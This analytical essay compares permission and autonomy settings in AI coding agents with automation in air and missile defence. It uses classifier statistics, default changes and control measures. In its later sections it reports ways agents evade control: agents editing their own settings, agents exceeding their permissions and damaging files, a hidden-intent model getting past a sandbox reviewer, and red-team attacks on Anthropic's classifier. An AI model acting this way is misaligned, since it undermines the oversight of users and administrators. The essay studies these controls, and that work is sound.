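Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects with real stakes. But users had picked their own modes and may have used them for different work. The percentages also leave out all unflagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, perhaps because auto mode sessions ran longer, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if it were no safer.

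Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation, especially that the classifier can protect users from hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

One independent experiment supports part of the result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others wrote a policy in advance about which consequences to allow. The written policies blocked less overreach than either of the other methods. In most cases of overreach, a person had explicitly approved the action when it came up.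 Approving actions one at a time therefore often failed here too, though the summary doesn't give rates to compare with Anthropic's 13.6% and 89%.

The poor result for written policies is a reason for caution about standing permissions, because the agent may encounter situations that the person who wrote the rule did not anticipate.

Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. People's decisions depended on how risky and far-reaching an action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. Time pressure and the importance of the task affected how closely they looked. These considerations are close to those in the expected-cost rule. But repeated approval could come from fatigue as much as from a settled preference, so the researchers advise against designing software that treats it as permission for the future.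 A "Don't ask again" option has this problem when a tired user chooses it.

Wu and colleagues found that the level of autonomy that developers reported giving their agents varied much more between developers than between types of work. The drone experiments in which extraverts chose higher automation hinted at a similar pattern. If the pattern is general, the mode someone selects depends more on who they are than on how dangerous the task is.

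*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them, or 28%, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do to the files, as when a prompt to run a short script doesn't show what is inside the script. As with weapon accidents, judging whether automatic approval is riskier would require knowing how common it is in ordinary use. The nearest available figure, the quarter of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode, is close to 28% but comes from a different group of users.

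A sandbox changes the choice between manual approval and automatic review because actions inside it need neither. Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 ran in the sandbox without needing approval. Auto-review judged the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of those denials and stopped to ask the user after 3. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. A person who gets 3 questions instead of 720 has a better chance of reading each one, though OpenAI hasn't reported whether people do.

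In Cursor's automatic review mode, about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. Gomes and McPeak add that some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. Blocking at that rate would help explain why people look for a way to turn the checks off.

### The change of default

Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. On 22 October it said that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps on those plans the following week. By November, its documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor on every plan. Sessions still start in Manual mode in some cases, such as for organisations that use its configuration for American health-privacy rules. Administrators can turn auto mode off.

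With auto mode as the default, a machine now approves actions for users who used to approve each one themselves, which gives the agent more autonomy, while users who used to bypass all checks would gain a reviewer. But a new default mainly affects people who never changed the old one, and those users were still in Manual mode. People who had made bypass mode their own default keep it, although Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that the mode was meant for people who were skipping permissions altogether, and that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The new default may therefore have less effect on the users auto mode was built for than on those who had the most to lose from it.

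How much that second group loses depends on how careful its members were. A person would have to be about six times as watchful as the average tester to catch 83% of real overreach, as the classifier does. Some developers surely are that watchful, at least for the first few prompts of the day. For the rest, the change probably prevents some accidents. Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves.

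Auto mode also lets the agent do more, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. If people miss 86% of dangerous commands and the classifier misses 11%, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than under human review. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more finished pieces of code, far below an eightfold increase. But finished code is a poor measure of how many commands an agent ran, especially if people now leave it working overnight.

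Other makers set different defaults. Cursor turned on automatic review for new users. In September 2026, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") still recommended asking for approval as the starting point for most tasks, and desktop users had to enable Auto-review or full access in the settings before either appeared in the menu. For its own employees, OpenAI turns on Auto-review and forbids full access, the least restrictive setting.

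Readers will need to interpret usage figures from after August 2026 differently because the default has changed. People who never opened the settings counted toward manual approval in February and now count toward auto mode, though they chose neither. The share of users who switch back to Manual mode, and the kinds of work they do it for, would now be more informative.

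## How far the weapon record applies to AI agents

Air defence crews and users of coding agents both decide how much a machine may do without approval, and both can slip into approving whatever it proposes. But crews usually stop requiring approval because a missile is seconds away, while developers do so because the prompts are annoying. Several other differences also affect which lessons apply to AI agents.

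### Six points of comparison

| | Air and missile defences | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on the user | Seconds to impact | Interruptions and waiting |
| Bad actions | Very rare per aircraft, but 2 of 11 American Patriot engagements in 2003 | Rare per action; about 1% of reviewed requests denied at OpenAI |
| Undoing a mistake | Hardly ever possible | Usually possible |
| Who may raise the setting | A captain, or whoever writes the unit's procedures | Usually the user, unless an administrator forbids it |
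| Training | Formal, though not always in the right things | None required |
| Enforcement | Partly in hardware | Mostly in software on the same computer |

An AI agent that asks for permission waits for the answer, so its user has almost unlimited time to decide. The user can spend five minutes on one doubtful command, which a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile can't do. But at 20 seconds each, the 720 actions needing approval in the sample from Trębacz and colleagues would take a person four hours to review, and few people would read the six-hundredth prompt with care.

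In both settings, when real threats are rare, mistakes can make up a large share of a system's interventions. Suppose one agent action in 1,000 is dangerous. A classifier that catches 83% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest, as Anthropic's did in its own tests, would block about five actions per 1,000, four of them by mistake. That share is far worse than Patriot's 2 in 11, but it matters much less because a mistakenly blocked agent can usually just try again, while Patriot's two mistakes killed three people.

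Agents also take few irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that outside developers had built on its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about eight irreversible ones, which a person could reasonably check. However, the figure relies on a model's classification of each action, and most of the agents had some safeguard that may have kept the share low. It is also an average over mostly office and programming work. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, contrasts an agent that saves code to a version-controlled project with one that sends commands to a chemical plant. The plant agent is much more like a missile battery than the coding agent is.

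The weapons compare better than the agents in the last three rows of the table. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which offers users a higher autonomy setting when they are most tired of the lower one. Users don't have to pass a course before switching. To use bypass mode, they accept one warning, which later sessions skip.

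Unlike a missile battery, a coding agent could change its own autonomy settings, because it can type and the settings are files on the computer where it works. To enforce the settings, Anthropic has the classifier block an agent that sends keystrokes to Claude Code's own window, and gives the settings files extra protection.

### Published scales of agent autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At level one, the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and tasks with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or before it takes a consequential action. An observer can watch and press an emergency off-switch. The paper treats the level as a design decision, and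 a very capable agent can still run at level one.

Zheng and colleagues build on this by grading what an agent can do separately from what an organisation allows it to do. The Patriot of 1984 would have scored high on the first scale and lower on the second, because it had an automatic mode that units were not supposed to use under early guidance.

The scales give different numbers to an arrangement in which a person must approve each consequential action. Feng and colleagues put it at the fourth of five levels, and Zheng and colleagues put it at the third. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also puts it at the third of five levels, but calls that level A2 because its numbering starts at zero. A regulation that said "no agent above level three" would be ambiguous unless it named the scale.

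Feng's fourth level is too broad for comparing AI agents with weapons. It covers both a Patriot operator who presses a switch for every launch and a Claude Code user in auto mode who hears nothing until the classifier has blocked the agent several times. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, makes the related complaint that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum for what the human must understand or be able to change.

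Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy level by giving it tasks without help, then adding more user involvement until it succeeds. This measures how much help the agent needs, but it is a poor guide to how much supervision the agent should have, because an agent could finish every task alone and still delete someone's files in the process.

### Rules for kinds of action

Aegis doctrine sets one degree of automation for responding to cruise missiles and another for responding to aircraft. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) treats this as human judgement exercised in advance, because the commander's intentions shape what the ship does without the commander deciding every case.

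The two leading coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, allow something similar. In Claude Code, deny rules apply even in bypass mode, and a developer can stay in auto mode while requiring human approval before code is sent to a shared project. In Codex, administrators can forbid particular commands or require approval for them, and when several rules match a command, the strictest one applies.

Most of what people want to forbid is hard to express as a built-in control. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public files in which developers give Claude Code standing instructions in ordinary language. A model picked out 870 security rules, and only about 4% to 16% of them matched a built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. A deny rule can enforce "never run npm publish" because it names a command, but not "never put customer secrets in logs", which requires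 recognising a secret. Developers who know about deny rules may put enforceable rules in the settings instead of these files, so the true share could be higher. Yan also found that developers can't tell from the file which sentences the software will enforce and which the model will only read.

Rules by type can fail on Patriot for a similar reason, since it mistook a jet for a ballistic missile in 2003.

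### A stop that works in every mode

The key on an Aegis ship cuts off firing no matter which doctrine is active. The closest equivalent in a coding agent is the Codex sandbox, which the operating system enforces separately from the approval policy. Claude Code's sandbox is less independent because, by default, the agent can retry a command outside it, and in bypass mode the retry needs no approval. A stricter setting disables these retries.

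It also matters how a stop behaves when something breaks. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains how a company can impose requirements that its staff can't override, such as a ban on full access. The company can keep these requirements on OpenAI's servers, but if a computer has no valid saved copy and can't download one, Codex starts without them. On the ship, by contrast, nothing fires if the key is missing. A company that wants the same certainty has to install its requirements on each machine as well.

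Agents are harder to stop safely than ships because they do useful work through the same channels that can do harm. A destroyer loses nothing by having its weapons disabled on a quiet day, but an agent without a network connection can't download the package it needs. Anthropic says anything that needs network access breaks the isolation of its own sandbox. Users who can't tolerate this restriction turn the sandbox off entirely. For its own staff, OpenAI uses a narrower stop that allows expected internet destinations, blocks some others and asks about unfamiliar ones. That is probably the better model, though it depends on how well the listed destinations are chosen.

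### Someone with authority to raise the setting

Raising the setting on an Aegis ship requires the captain's authority. A collision in August 2017 shows what can happen when control is easier to transfer. The American destroyer *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. As DiNapoli recounts, the crew was steering in a backup mode that let other stations take control on their own. Steering control moved to another station by accident, and the crew became confused.

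Company administrators can fill the captain's role for agents. In Claude Code, they can disable bypass mode or auto mode for everyone. Even without an administrator, a user can't enter bypass mode in a session that started without it enabled. A project's settings files can't turn it on either, so downloading a stranger's project doesn't raise anyone's autonomy setting. In Codex, if a user overrides the automated reviewer's denial of an action, the reviewer takes the override into account but can deny the action again under the company's policy.

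Feng and colleagues go further and propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may run. Each certificate would cover one set of tools and one environment, and a change to either would require renewal. Coding agents gain new tools so often that the certifiers would struggle to keep up.

Naming a person as responsible can also produce someone to blame without giving anyone more control. After the *McCain* collision, the Navy charged the captain with homicide. Federal investigators found that the design of the steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, yet nobody responsible for the design is known to have faced consequences. An administrator who signs for a setting but can't see what agents do under it would be in the captain's position. A developer working alone already holds every role, so a rule about who has authority does little except make the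 developer pause.

### Rehearsal with the effects disabled

Plan mode in Claude Code seems equivalent to an Aegis crew testing its doctrine with the key off. But in a terminal session where bypass mode is available, Claude Code instructs the model not to edit during planning and doesn't block the edit if the model attempts one anyway.

Even a plan mode that reliably blocked every action would teach operators less than the ship's rehearsal does. An airliner flies the same course whether or not the ship's weapons are live, so the crew learns what the doctrine would have done. But an agent's next action depends on the result of its last one. In one case that Anthropic describes, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier stopped it. A rehearsal that simulated a successful upload would not have reached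 that dangerous step.

A realistic copy of the environment, including its failures, would come closer, but building one for every project is expensive. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) suggests a cheaper alternative for new skills. The agent first only observes, then produces drafts that a supervisor reviews in full before they take effect. This works better for letters and reports than for long chains of commands.

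### Automatic return to a lower setting

Patriot's usual autonomy setting drifted upward partly because nothing brought it back down. In Codex, a company can set starting values that are restored at every launch, so a user who raises the setting keeps the change only until the next launch. Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after actions are repeatedly blocked, but it resumes once the user approves the prompted action.

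Weber and Taneja deliberately make autonomy harder for an agent to gain than to lose. An agent rises a level on one skill only when its work has needed fewer corrections and a person has recorded an authorisation. It drops a level automatically if corrections become too frequent. They acknowledge that the rule is weak when a reviewer stops reading, because that reviewer makes no corrections. They recommend planting occasional errors to check that the reviewer is still reading. Their small trial measured the quality of written answers, so it doesn't show whether the rule prevents harm.

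Automatic return to a lower autonomy setting suits agents better than weapons in one respect, because an agent that stops overnight wastes some hours, while dropping to manual during a raid could be fatal for a ship. But the lower setting may not be safer. When Claude Code leaves auto mode, it restores the broad permissions that auto mode had suspended, such as one for any Python command. Returning to prompts also makes the user responsible for catching dangerous commands, and Anthropic's figures show that users catch far fewer of them than auto mode does. Users may pay more attention to a prompt that follows several blocked commands than to the fortieth routine one, but nobody has published a test of that.

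### Does a person's approval make an agent safer?

If Anthropic's classifier does catch several times as many dangerous commands as ordinary users would, a law requiring a person to approve every action would make agents slower and more dangerous. Anthropic opposes such requirements and would instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells the product that the requirement would burden, but that doesn't determine whether its argument is sound.

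Davidovic reached a similar position on weapons before these agents existed. If a system measurably works better without a person confirming each target, then safety is no reason to add one. Davidovic also doubts that the confirmation is always an independent check. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and when operators wrongly reject good recommendations, the developers change the display. In one of Davidovic's imagined cases, testers distrust the computer whenever a target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers remove the misleading detail, and the testers then correctly agree with the computer more often. The operator's agreement is now partly a product of the design, so an official who hears that a human approves every strike may be more reassured than the facts justify.

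DiNapoli quotes a former C-RAM gun operator who describes the job as pressing one button that lets the weapon track and destroy the projectile, at a pace close to the limit of what people can react to. DiNapoli draws a different conclusion from such cases and wants the Pentagon to require meaningful human control, exercised partly during design and testing. The two positions are closer than they sound, because under both, a person who presses a button without understanding what is on the screen adds little.

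However, the check will sometimes be wrong, and someone has to notice. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of real overreach and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut the mistaken blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. A user who sees only that the interruptions have stopped cannot tell which trade-off the designers chose, or whether it still holds after an update.

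A flaw in the check also affects everyone at once. Copies of one classifier tend to miss the same thing, whereas tired developers miss different things on different days, so an attacker who finds a gap in the classifier can use it repeatedly. The safety company Apollo Research found such gaps when it attacked Anthropic's classifier, and after repairs the miss rate on its artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a second outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent in auto mode succeeded. That result is weak evidence for the classifier, which had almost nothing to catch, because fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeeded even in bypass mode.

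Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could get past OpenAI's reviewer, which judges requests to leave the sandbox. The model could make a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. Users also can't rely on the agent to call for help, since *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that the agents it studied did not reliably recognise when a situation was beyond them and hand control to a person. Anthropic's data are more encouraging. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, but the data don't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

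People could monitor the check without answering every prompt. They could examine a sample of the actions it allowed, and plant harmless copies of dangerous commands to see whether it catches them. With 100 planted commands a month, a check that catches 89% would miss about 11. If an update cut its catch rate to 70%, the misses would rise to about 30, and somebody would notice. Planted commands would also show whether a human reviewer was still paying attention.

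Whoever finds the fault must also be able to act on it. Tests revealed that Patriot could confuse one track with another, but its developers never fully fixed the problem. Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its own servers, so it could respond to a bad classifier far faster than the Army responded to Patriot's faults. New sessions would then start in Manual mode, and users would have to approve prompts again.
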